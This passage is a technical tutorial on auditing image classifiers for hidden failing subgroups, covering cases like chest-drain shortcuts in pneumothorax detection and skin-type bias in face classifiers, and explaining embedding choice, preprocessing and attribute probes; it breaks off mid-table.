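# Finding a Classifier's Failures and Biases with Frozen Pretrained Embedding Models

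## Hidden groups of errors and the models used to find them

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" for an X-ray, or "female" or "male" for a face. Developers usually report its quality as an average over a test set. Slice discovery is the search for groups of inputs on which a classifier does much worse than elsewhere, including groups that nobody has labelled. The usual approach is to use a second, pretrained model to turn each image or text in the test set into a list of numbers, then look for regions of the resulting space where the classifier's errors cluster.

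A much-cited case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up plainly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains by hand and measured the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, and 0.77 for those without.

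The model was partly detecting the chest drains used to treat collapsed lungs. It performed well on average because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, but it performed worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

### What an average hides

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images contains a group of 50 on which the classifier mostly fails:

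| Group | Images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 950 | 95% | about 48 |
| Failing group | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| All images | 1,000 | about 92% | about 78 |

The failing group makes up 5% of the images and nearly 40% of the errors, but it lowers overall accuracy by less than three points. If the group shrank to 1% of the images, overall accuracy would be above 94%, though the failure would be just as bad for the people in the group.

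Accuracy can also hide a failure on a whole class. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a collapsed lung, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate. Medical papers therefore report sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive, and specificity, the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. The model that labels everyone healthy has a sensitivity of 0%, a specificity of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as coin-flipping would give. These measures expose the drain problem only if someone computes them separately for patients with and without drains.

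### What counts as an error slice

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a recognisable attribute and on which the classifier does markedly worse. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give this a formal statement. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its true label and $h$ the classifier. Let $S$ equal 1 for inputs inside a group and 0 for inputs outside it, and let $\ell$ be a score such as accuracy, where higher is better. The classifier underperforms on the group if

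$$E[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S=1] \; < \; E[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S=0] - \varepsilon$$

In words, the average score inside the group is lower than the average score outside it by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. The margin depends on the application; Eyuboglu and colleagues used ten points of accuracy in their experiments with trained classifiers. In the table above, the gap is 55 points. The group is compared with the examples outside it because a large failing group lowers the overall average, so comparing it with that average would understate the gap.

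A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a set of labelled examples, but no values of $S$, and has to return its own groups of examples. Eyuboglu and colleagues count the result as a success if, for every true error slice, members of that slice make up more than a chosen share of at least one returned group. In practice, they measure precision-at-10, which is the share of true slice members among the ten inputs that the method places most firmly in a group. The score reflects a group's purity but not its completeness, so a method can score 1.0 after finding ten images of a slice that has hundreds. Computing it also requires knowing the true slice, so researchers mostly use it on failures they have planted themselves.

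The definition requires both underperformance and coherence, and either is easy to meet alone. The set of all the classifier's mistakes has an accuracy of zero but may have nothing else in common, while a cluster of near-identical photographs is coherent but may be classified well. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, the same team's plain-language account, shows why both matter. The team audited a standard image classifier's ability to recognise cars and found weak groups that appeared to be car interiors and racing cars. Because each group has a recognisable theme, people can judge whether it matters for their use. A maker of self-driving taxis can probably ignore both groups, while a sports broadcaster would want the racing cars fixed.

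### Three common causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them by cause: rare subgroups, spurious correlations and mislabelled subgroups.

A rare subgroup contributes little to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so a model can reach a low loss without learning that subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this in a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 0.981 over 643 fractures but 0.911 on the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Models can still do well on some rare subgroups. In MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", metal hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model detected those better than any others because metal is easy to see on an X-ray.

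A spurious correlation is a link between the label and an irrelevant feature that holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere. Examples in the Domino survey include the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs, and the link between melanoma and the violet ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles, which some melanoma detectors came to rely on. A model that relies on drains will both miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain and raise false alarms for patients who have a drain but no collapse.

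Newer and larger models still have this problem. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the output of each of eight frozen pretrained image models. On the smallest quarter of collapsed lungs, where the visible signs are faintest, the best model reached a sensitivity of 0.967 when the image showed a tube, but no model beat chance when it didn't. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that five of six models did better on images with drains. The sixth was close to chance at detecting collapsed lungs, so it is weak evidence against this pattern.

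Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, with an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. But they split both the pneumothorax images and the images without pneumothorax by whether a drain was present, so within each group either every image has a drain or none does. The drain therefore cannot help to identify pneumothorax within a group, and a small gap between the groups is compatible with heavy reliance on drains overall.

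The third cause is mislabelled subgroups. A radiologist who checked MURA found that 92% of fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were, probably because doctors tend not to record findings they consider unimportant. The AUC was 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Some of that gap may come from errors in the test labels rather than from the model, since the same unreliable labels are used for both training and scoring.

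The causes overlap. Degenerative disease is also visually subtle, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues treat subtlety as a cause in its own right.

### Why the group labels are missing

If every X-ray were labelled "drain" or "no drain", an auditor could simply compare the classifier's performance on the two groups. Usually there is no such label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the resulting problem, in which the data contain unrecorded subsets and the classifier performs differently on them. Datasets carry the coarse labels that the original task needed. For example, "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, both at the centre of the lung and at its edge. A hospital could write a longer list of subtypes and pay experts to apply it, but the list would contain only the subtypes its writers thought of, and a new treatment or device could make it out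 of date.

Even the much-studied chest drain lacks good labels. Human annotators had marked drains only in the CXR14 images that show a collapsed lung, so Pedersen and colleagues used a model's predictions for the rest. They looked at five of these images and found drains in three that the model had labelled "no drain".

Attributes that hospitals record, such as age and sex, can miss the groups on which a classifier performs poorly. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes to compare grouping by those attributes with discovering groups automatically. Automatic discovery repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Grouping by the recorded attributes revealed no accuracy that low, and the discovered groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity.

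Errors concentrated in an unlabelled group can cause social harm when the group consists of people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Their overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Existing face datasets had no skin-type labels and consisted largely of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of this dataset and more than 60% of each classifier's errors.

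*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the audited companies responded by updating their systems, which substantially narrowed the gaps. But similar failures keep appearing. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes tests of the face-search tool in the UK's Police National Database. At one of the tool's lower settings, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office said it had since bought a different algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

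Checking demographic groups one by one can also miss failures. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) combined race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses, and found combinations on which gender classifiers scored up to 26 points below their overall accuracy. Their method needs a label for every attribute in the combination, so finding a group that nobody has thought to name requires another way to decide which inputs are alike.

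### Embeddings and the outside model

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an image or text so that similar inputs get similar lists. In the eight models that Li and colleagues compared, the list for a whole image had between 512 and 1,536 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with photographs of racing cars lying near one another and far from photographs of kitchens.

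The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$ when they are drawn as arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in slightly different directions and have a similarity of 0.96.

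CLIP, the embedding model that comes up most often in this work, places images and sentences in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, an $N \times N$ table in which only the $N$ entries on the diagonal are real pairs. Training raises those and lowers the rest. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied by a learned scale factor, the loss is

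$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when CLIP matches each image to its own caption in the batch, and the second is small when it matches each caption to its own image. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so CLIP had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones. It was trained without a list of classes, so it had to learn whatever helps match images with descriptions, including settings, objects, styles and printed words as well as the main subject.

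An outside model's breadth is useful to an auditor because the classifier under audit may have learned to discard information that its own task did not reward. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a classifier's internal features were generally worse for discovering groups of errors than an outside model's features. Using an outside model also means the auditor doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. For example, Microsoft and Face++ gave their customers only a "male" or "female" label, but an auditor can still embed the test photographs with CLIP, mark the ones the vendor got wrong, and see where they cluster. CLIP's weights stay frozen, so the positions of the images do not depend on the errors under study.

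However, the audit can't distinguish images that differ only in something the outside model's embedding ignores, even if the classifier treats them differently. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes deep networks to ignore nuisance variation, but differences in how a scanner formed the image can cause errors. An embedding can also contain information that is hard to see in a plot. Sourget and colleagues plotted medical embeddings in two dimensions and saw no pattern by sex or age, yet small classifiers trained on the same embeddings predicted both better than chance.

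### The steps of an audit

1. Collect held-out data: labelled examples on which the classifier under audit was not trained.
2. Record the classifier's prediction for each example and mark it right or wrong.
3. Compute an embedding of each example with a frozen model.
4. Measure performance on every group that someone can name in advance.
5. Train an error probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the embedding whether the classifier under audit is wrong.
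6. Cluster the embeddings to propose failing groups that nobody has named.
7. Describe each proposed group in words.
8. Test on fresh data whether the performance gap is real.
9. Look for the cause, for instance by editing the suspected feature out of the images.

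## Preparing the data and choosing an embedding model

The later steps of an audit all use one table. Each row holds an example's true label, the classifier's prediction and the example's embedding. The choice of examples and embedding model therefore limits what the audit can find.

### Splitting the data

A modern network makes almost no mistakes on its own training images, so auditing it requires held-out data. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a network to label faces as "old" or "young" on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They picked the training images so that old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. The network's training error was close to zero, but on test images it correctly labeled about 90% of the old men and only 54% of the old women.

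The held-out data also have to contain enough errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network reaches 93% accuracy, so 10,000 held-out images yield about 700 errors, or 70 per class. Jain and colleagues thought this accuracy left too few errors, so they ran most of their CIFAR-10 experiments on a weaker network trained on a fifth of the data. An auditor can't weaken the classifier, so they need more held-out data when the classifier is more accurate.

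Rare groups make this harder, since a group that makes up 1% of inputs has only ten members among 1,000 examples. For their main test on faces, Jain and colleagues used held-out data with equal numbers of old women, old men, young women and young men. When they repeated the test with held-out data that had the same four-to-one imbalance as the training data, their method still found the gender pattern, but it had fewer examples of the hard groups to learn from. Auditors can balance held-out data only across groups they can already name.

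Wrong labels in the held-out data can make correct predictions look like errors. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, audited a hair-colour classifier on CelebA and sorted the images labelled "not blond" by how badly the classifier did on them. The images it did worst on included women with blond hair. Such mislabelled images are worth checking for among the highest-loss examples before searching for groups.

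Auditors then divide the held-out data into a discovery set, in which they search for failing groups, and a test set, on which they measure the classifier's accuracy for those groups. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a random 10% of inputs. A random group of 20 examples will have two errors on average, but about one group in 90 will have six or more. A search through 200 such groups would turn up about two with an accuracy of 70% or less, but the classifier would be about 90% accurate on fresh examples from either group.

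Measuring a classifier's performance on a group with new examples requires a rule for deciding which examples belong to the group. Many clustering methods provide such a rule. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 178,684 chest X-rays, fitted clusters on another 22,263, and used those clusters to group the final 22,281. Yu and colleagues' method returns only a list of examples, so they trained a small network on the embeddings to recognise other members of the group.

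The test set should also not be used to choose settings, such as the size of a group or the embedding model. Yu and colleagues split their discovery set in half and searched one half with several settings. They kept the setting that gave the most coherent group on the other half, provided that the group's accuracy was at least 15 points below the overall accuracy.

Two kinds of leakage can compromise the split between discovery and test sets. If images from one patient appear in both, the test set is no longer independent. This is a risk in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays with 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, an average of more than three each. Auditors who train their own embedding model also have to keep its training data separate. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on 70% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection, and kept its training examples out of the discovery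 and test sets.

### What preprocessing does to distances

Most auditors transform embeddings before looking for groups, which can change which examples count as neighbours.

Jain and colleagues start by rescaling each coordinate. If coordinate $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over the training images, they replace $z_k$ with

$$z'_k = \frac{z_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

They call this whitening, though the word often also implies removing the correlations between coordinates. The squared distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ becomes

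$$\lVert u' - v' \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{(u_k - v_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

so a coordinate that varies little now counts as much as one that varies a lot. That helps if a few large coordinates were drowning out the rest, and hurts if the small ones are mostly noise.

Subtracting the mean from a set of embeddings doesn't change the distances between them, but it can greatly change the angles. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the mean is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Something similar can happen with image-text models, because the image embeddings may share a large common component. Sourget and colleagues found a pronounced gap between image embeddings and text embeddings in most of the medical models they examined.

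The next step is usually to divide each embedding by its length. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

so a clustering method that uses ordinary distance will then follow cosine similarity. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart before this step and identical after it. Any information in the lengths is gone.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces how many numbers each embedding contains. It finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It keeps only the leading directions. Eyuboglu and colleagues used PCA to reduce embeddings of more than 256 numbers to 128, mainly to speed up clustering. Distances between examples can shrink but not grow, because PCA removes any differences along the discarded directions.

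PCA may discard the feature that defines a small failing group, because it ranks directions by variance and rare features contribute little variance. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of the images and shifts their embeddings by a distance $\delta$, it adds a variance of $p(1-p)\delta^2$ along the direction of the shift. A feature in half the images adds $0.25\,\delta^2$, while one in 1% of them adds about $0.01\,\delta^2$, roughly 25 times less.

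Very short embeddings can still work well if the reduction preserves neighbourhoods instead of variance. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced PlaneSpot, a method that clusters a two-dimensional version of the classifier's own activations. It compared several ways of reducing the activations to two dimensions, scoring each by the share of planted failures that PlaneSpot recovered. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, PCA scored 0.70 and t-SNE, which is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close even if this distorts larger distances, scored 0.86. On photographs, they scored 0.33 and 0.48. With scvis, a relative of t-SNE that PlaneSpot normally uses, keeping more dimensions lowered the score, from 0.85 with two to 0.53 with sixteen.

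Yu and colleagues also favour neighbourhoods. They link each example to its ten nearest neighbours and score a group by how many of those links stay inside it. A good measure of coherence should improve as a group becomes more specific. Their score improved for every pair of groups they compared in CelebA, but variance, which depends on ordinary distance, sometimes got worse, rising from 36.2 for all blond people to 39.6 for blond men. Their plots also show clearer clusters with t-SNE than with PCA, but this is weaker evidence because t-SNE is designed to place neighbours close together.

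A sensible compromise is to cluster on a reduced embedding and train probes on the full one, because the probes can then pick up attributes that the reduced version hides. The auditor should compute the means, standard deviations and principal components on the discovery set or the training data, then apply them unchanged to the test set.

### The classifier's own activations or an outside model

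An auditor with access to the classifier can use its activations, the numbers in its last layer before the output, as embeddings. *CB-SLICE* (2026) and similar work support using the classifier's own representations. *CB-SLICE* searches for groups in a layer of human-readable concepts, which ties each group directly to the classifier's decisions, but the classifier must be built with such a layer. For ordinary classifiers, most of the evidence favours embeddings from a separate model.

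The largest comparison of embeddings is in Domino, where Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the clustering method fixed, varied the embedding, and measured precision-at-10 on planted failures. Some of their classifiers were real networks. Others were synthetic, meaning the team drew predictions at random instead of running a network. On photographs, these predictions were 40% accurate inside the planted slice and 75% accurate outside it.

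With synthetic classifiers on photographs, CLIP reached a precision-at-10 of 0.570. That was 9 points above BiT, an image-only model trained on labelled photographs, and 23 points above a network with random weights. With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT tied, and both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifiers' own activations.

The result with trained classifiers is closer to a real audit but noisier, because a trained network also has weaknesses that nobody planted, and finding those doesn't count toward a method's score. On this evidence, the main reason to prefer CLIP to an image-only model is that CLIP can also match groups with words.

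The classifier's activations did much better on spurious correlations, where they came much closer to CLIP's performance. Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a classifier has to represent any feature it relies on. If a network uses drains to detect collapsed lungs, its activations will probably separate images with drains from images without. But a network that fails on a rare subgroup may never have learned to distinguish that subgroup from the rest of the data.

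Jain and colleagues got a worse result for the classifier's activations, even on a spurious correlation. They trained error probes on the faces data using features from CLIP, from Inception V3 (an image-only network trained on the ImageNet photo collection), and from the classifier itself. Inception V3 features were only slightly worse than CLIP's for picking out old women and young men. The probe on the classifier's own activations did little more than reproduce the classifier's confidence. It also predicted that every training image was classified correctly, so it couldn't identify hard training images to give extra weight.

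They suggest that the network had memorised the few old women in its training set, so its activations for those images differed from its activations for new images of old women. This may explain the difference from Domino, where Eyuboglu and colleagues stopped training early, before their networks could memorise as much.

The experiments with PlaneSpot seem to support using the classifier's activations instead. On the computer-generated shapes, PlaneSpot recovered 88% of the planted failures and Spotlight 79%, both using the classifier's activations. Domino, which used CLIP, recovered 64%. The results of the methods that used the classifier's activations also depended less on which features defined a failure.

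But the test probably favoured them. The team planted each failure by mislabelling every training image in a group, and the networks ended up wrong on almost all of that group and right on 99% of everything else. To do that, a network has to recognise the group, so its activations encode the group. CLIP was trained on web images, which look little like the test's drawings of striped squares. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, Domino recovered 38% of failures and Spotlight 14%, and a follow-up experiment traced part of that difference to CLIP. PlaneSpot still led with 48%, which shows that the clustering method can matter as much as the embedding.

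Among outside models, the exact choice may matter little for photographs. Yu and colleagues searched for failing groups in their hair-colour classifier with three of them:

| Embedding model | Accuracy on failing group, blond | Accuracy on failing group, not blond |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer version | 33.8% | 75.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 29.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 32.8% | 67.0% |
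| All images in the class | 76.4% | 98.2% |

All three models led to groups with far lower accuracy than the class as a whole, and the sampled images in the blond groups looked coherent with each model. This test used a single dataset with a strong, well-known failure on blond men, so it can't show how the models would compare on a subtle failure.

*HiBug2* (2025) notes that general-purpose embedding spaces such as CLIP's are entangled, meaning that they mix many attributes, so clusters may not follow the attributes that matter for a particular task. For example, photographs of dogs might cluster by breed when the classifier's errors depend on lighting. Its method avoids this problem by generating a list of relevant attributes and labelling the images with them before looking for failures.

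### Models trained on specialist data

CLIP's training data contained few X-rays and no brain recordings. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent both poorly, so they trained their own models on medical data paired with doctors' reports.

For chest X-rays, they compared two image-text models trained on MIMIC-CXR with BiT (an ImageNet network) and with the classifier's activations. With synthetic classifiers, the better image-text model, ConVIRT, had a precision-at-10 of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. With trained classifiers, the classifier's activations again did worst on rare and mislabelled subgroups but were competitive on spurious correlations.

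The 7-point gain may be smaller elsewhere, because ConVIRT was trained on images and reports from the same hospital. The comparison also didn't include general CLIP, so it doesn't show that a specialist model performs better than CLIP. Bissoto and colleagues found similar performance gaps with CLIP and with BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image-text model.

The approach also works on data other than images. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 12-second recordings of brain activity (EEG), 6,254 in all, paired with neurologists' reports. In tests with synthetic classifiers, its embeddings gave a precision-at-10 of 0.697, against 0.532 for the activations of a trained seizure classifier. There were only 30 test settings, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.605 to 0.784 and 0.459 to 0.608). Still, the model was trained on far fewer pairs than CLIP's 400 million, so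 a hospital with a few years of reports could plausibly train a useful model of its own.

### Adding reports and metadata

Medical images usually come with a written report and with metadata, such as the angle of the X-ray. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, tested whether these help find a classifier's failures. They turned the metadata into short sentences and used BiomedCLIP to embed the image, the report and the metadata separately. Then they joined the three embeddings end to end with equal weight, reduced the number of dimensions with PCA, and clustered the result with Domino's method.

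They planted three failures in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR:

- **Spurious correlation:** in the training data for a collapsed-lung classifier, support devices such as tubes went mostly with healthy lungs.
- **Rare subgroup:** only 2% of the positive training images for an enlarged-heart classifier showed the chest from the side.
- **Mislabelled subgroup:** the team flipped the labels of 30% of the positive frontal images for a third classifier.

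Each experiment ran 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, a fifth of them from the failing group. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute, with no clustering. The other figures are mean precision-at-10:

| Embedding | Spurious correlation | Rare subgroup | Mislabelled subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
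| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image + report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image + metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report + metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Image + report + metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The method scored 0.909 with metadata alone, but the planted failure concerned side-view images and the metadata record the view, so the input nearly contained the answer. An auditor with that field could have found the failure without any embedding, by comparing accuracy on side and frontal views. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the method finds failures that no metadata field records.

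Metadata alone did worst on the mislabelled subgroup, although the view also defined that failure. More than half of the runs produced no valid group. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small test set, since the failing group had only about 60 images and the clustering method is biased toward large clusters. When they raised the group's share from 20% to 30%, results improved for every embedding.

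Image plus metadata was the only combination to beat images alone on all three failures, by 7, 14 and 2 points. Joining everything was never the best option. On the mislabelled subgroup, only three of the seven embeddings beat the baseline.

These scores are also higher than an auditor should expect, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five groups in each run, and picking the best one requires knowing the planted failure. Reports are another problem because radiologists write them after seeing the image, so they often state the diagnosis and may not exist yet when the classifier runs.

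### Newer encoders

Most of these comparisons use CLIP models from 2021. Two popular successors are SigLIP 2, an image-text model from Google, and DINOv3, an image-only model from Meta trained without labels or captions. The recent tests below don't measure slice discovery, so they are only an indirect guide.

*RADIO1D* (2026) compared the internal features of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. DINOv3's features followed the image's layout closely, changing smoothly across fur or a leaf. The model does very well at tasks such as outlining objects but was weaker at reading text in images. SigLIP 2's features were noisier from place to place, but they align well with language. This suggests using DINOv3 for failures that depend on fine visual detail and SigLIP 2 for failures the auditor wants to describe in words.

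Image-only models in this family may be less suited to finding failures among images that share a style. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) found that the previous version, DINOv2, was good at retrieving images with the same content but poor at retrieving those in the same style. Using CLIP, Yu and colleagues found one failing group made up of women in vintage-style photographs, which DINOv2 might not have grouped together.

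*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) also showed that many image models pick up traces of the camera and of file compression that people can't see. In web data, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a model can use those traces as a clue to the subject. Strengthening such correlations in the training data made the traces interfere more with the resulting models' predictions of what an image showed.

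If an auditor's images come from two hospitals with different equipment, some clusters may reflect the equipment. The auditor can check for this by training a probe to predict each image's source from its embedding. DINOv2 is reportedly among the models least sensitive to such differences, probably because its training blurred images and altered their colours. Low sensitivity is an advantage if the equipment is irrelevant to the classifier's errors, but a drawback if the equipment causes them.

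Larger embeddings also need more data. The DINOv3 models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) produce between 384 and 4,096 numbers per image. When there are fewer examples than numbers per image, a linear probe can usually separate "right" from "wrong" perfectly, even if those labels are random. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained a small network on the 4,096 numbers to diagnose chest X-rays, and even that network had about 2.1 million adjustable parameters. An audit with a few hundred errors would do better with a smaller model or PCA.

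### Which embedding to use

| Situation | Start with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | CLIP or a newer image-text model | It matches image-only models on trained classifiers and can help describe the groups |
| Medical or other specialist images | An image-text model trained on similar data, with CLIP as a second opinion | Specialist models beat image-only ones on planted failures, but their advantage over CLIP is unproven |
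| Specialist data with reports but no suitable model | A small model trained on separate pairs of data and reports | A few thousand pairs were enough for EEG |
| A suspected spurious correlation, with access to the classifier | The classifier's activations as well as an outside model | A classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it |
| Fine visual detail | An image-only model such as DINOv3 | Its features follow the layout of the image closely, though its value for slice discovery is untested |
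| Detailed metadata | A direct comparison of the recorded groups, then image and metadata embeddings together | A recorded attribute needs no clustering, and the combination beat images alone on all three planted failures |

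## Measuring performance on groups that can be named in advance

Suppose an auditor suspects that an image classifier does worse on outdoor photographs, but nobody has labelled the photographs as indoor or outdoor. The auditor can test this without labelling the whole test set, because outdoor and indoor scenes usually lie in different parts of an embedding space such as CLIP's. A few hundred hand-labelled examples may be enough to train a simple model to tell them apart.

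### Training an attribute probe

An attribute probe is a simple classifier that recognises a named attribute from an embedding. Most auditors use logistic regression, which turns an embedding $z$ into a probability that the attribute is present:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the embedding and $b$ is a constant. Given $n$ labelled examples, with $a_i = 1$ if example $i$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

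$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[a_i \log p(z_i) + (1-a_i)\log(1-p(z_i))\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is large when the probabilities fit the labels badly. The second part, known as regularisation, penalises large weights. A probe with fewer labels than weights can usually fit the labels perfectly, and without a penalty, training would then keep enlarging the weights and make the probe ever more certain. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. The auditor chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation. For each candidate value, the auditor trains the probe on four-fifths of the labels and scores it on the rest, rotating through all five parts, and then keeps the value that scores best.

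The audit then runs as follows:

1. Label about 300 images from the discovery set as outdoors or indoors. If the attribute is rare, add likely examples until there are at least 50 positives.
2. Fit the probe on their embeddings.
3. Apply it to every image in the test set.
4. Check by hand a random 100 of the images it marked "outdoors" and a random 100 of those it marked "indoors".
5. Compare the classifier's error rates on the two groups.

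The fourth step gives the probe's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its "outdoors" outputs that are right, and its negative predictive value (NPV), the same share for "indoors". Both depend on how common the attribute is, so the auditor has to measure them on the test set. A probe that correctly labels 90% of outdoor photographs and mislabels 10% of indoor ones has a PPV of 0.90 if half the images are outdoors, but only 0.50 if a tenth are. Checking 100 images also gives a fairly rough estimate. If 80 of 100 "outdoors" outputs are right, the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.87.

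### How the probe's mistakes change the gap

A probe that makes mistakes puts some indoor photographs in the outdoor group and some outdoor photographs in the indoor group. Let the classifier's true accuracy be $A_1$ outdoors and $A_0$ indoors. Assume that the probe's mistakes are independent of the classifier's errors, meaning that the classifier does equally well on outdoor photographs the probe caught and on those it missed, and likewise for indoor ones. The accuracy on each group that the probe creates is then a weighted average:

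$$\text{marked outdoors: } \text{PPV} \cdot A_1 + (1-\text{PPV}) \cdot A_0$$

$$\text{marked indoors: } (1-\text{NPV}) \cdot A_1 + \text{NPV} \cdot A_0$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)(A_0 - A_1)$$

If the true accuracies are 0.70 outdoors and 0.90 indoors, and the probe has a PPV of 0.80 and an NPV of 0.95, the observed accuracies are 0.74 and 0.89. The multiplier is 0.75, so the true gap of 0.20 is observed as 0.15. An auditor who trusts the assumption can divide the observed gap by 0.75 to recover the true one.

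The assumption often fails because dark or blurred images are hard for both models. The table below shows 1,000 images with the same true accuracies, PPV and NPV as before. Only the overlap between the probe's errors and the classifier's errors changes.

| | Images | Errors if independent | Errors if the classifier fails on every outdoor image the probe missed | Errors if the classifier fails on every indoor image the probe wrongly flagged |
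|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked outdoors, truly outdoors | 160 | 48 | 20 | 48 |
| Marked outdoors, truly indoors | 40 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Marked indoors, truly outdoors | 40 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
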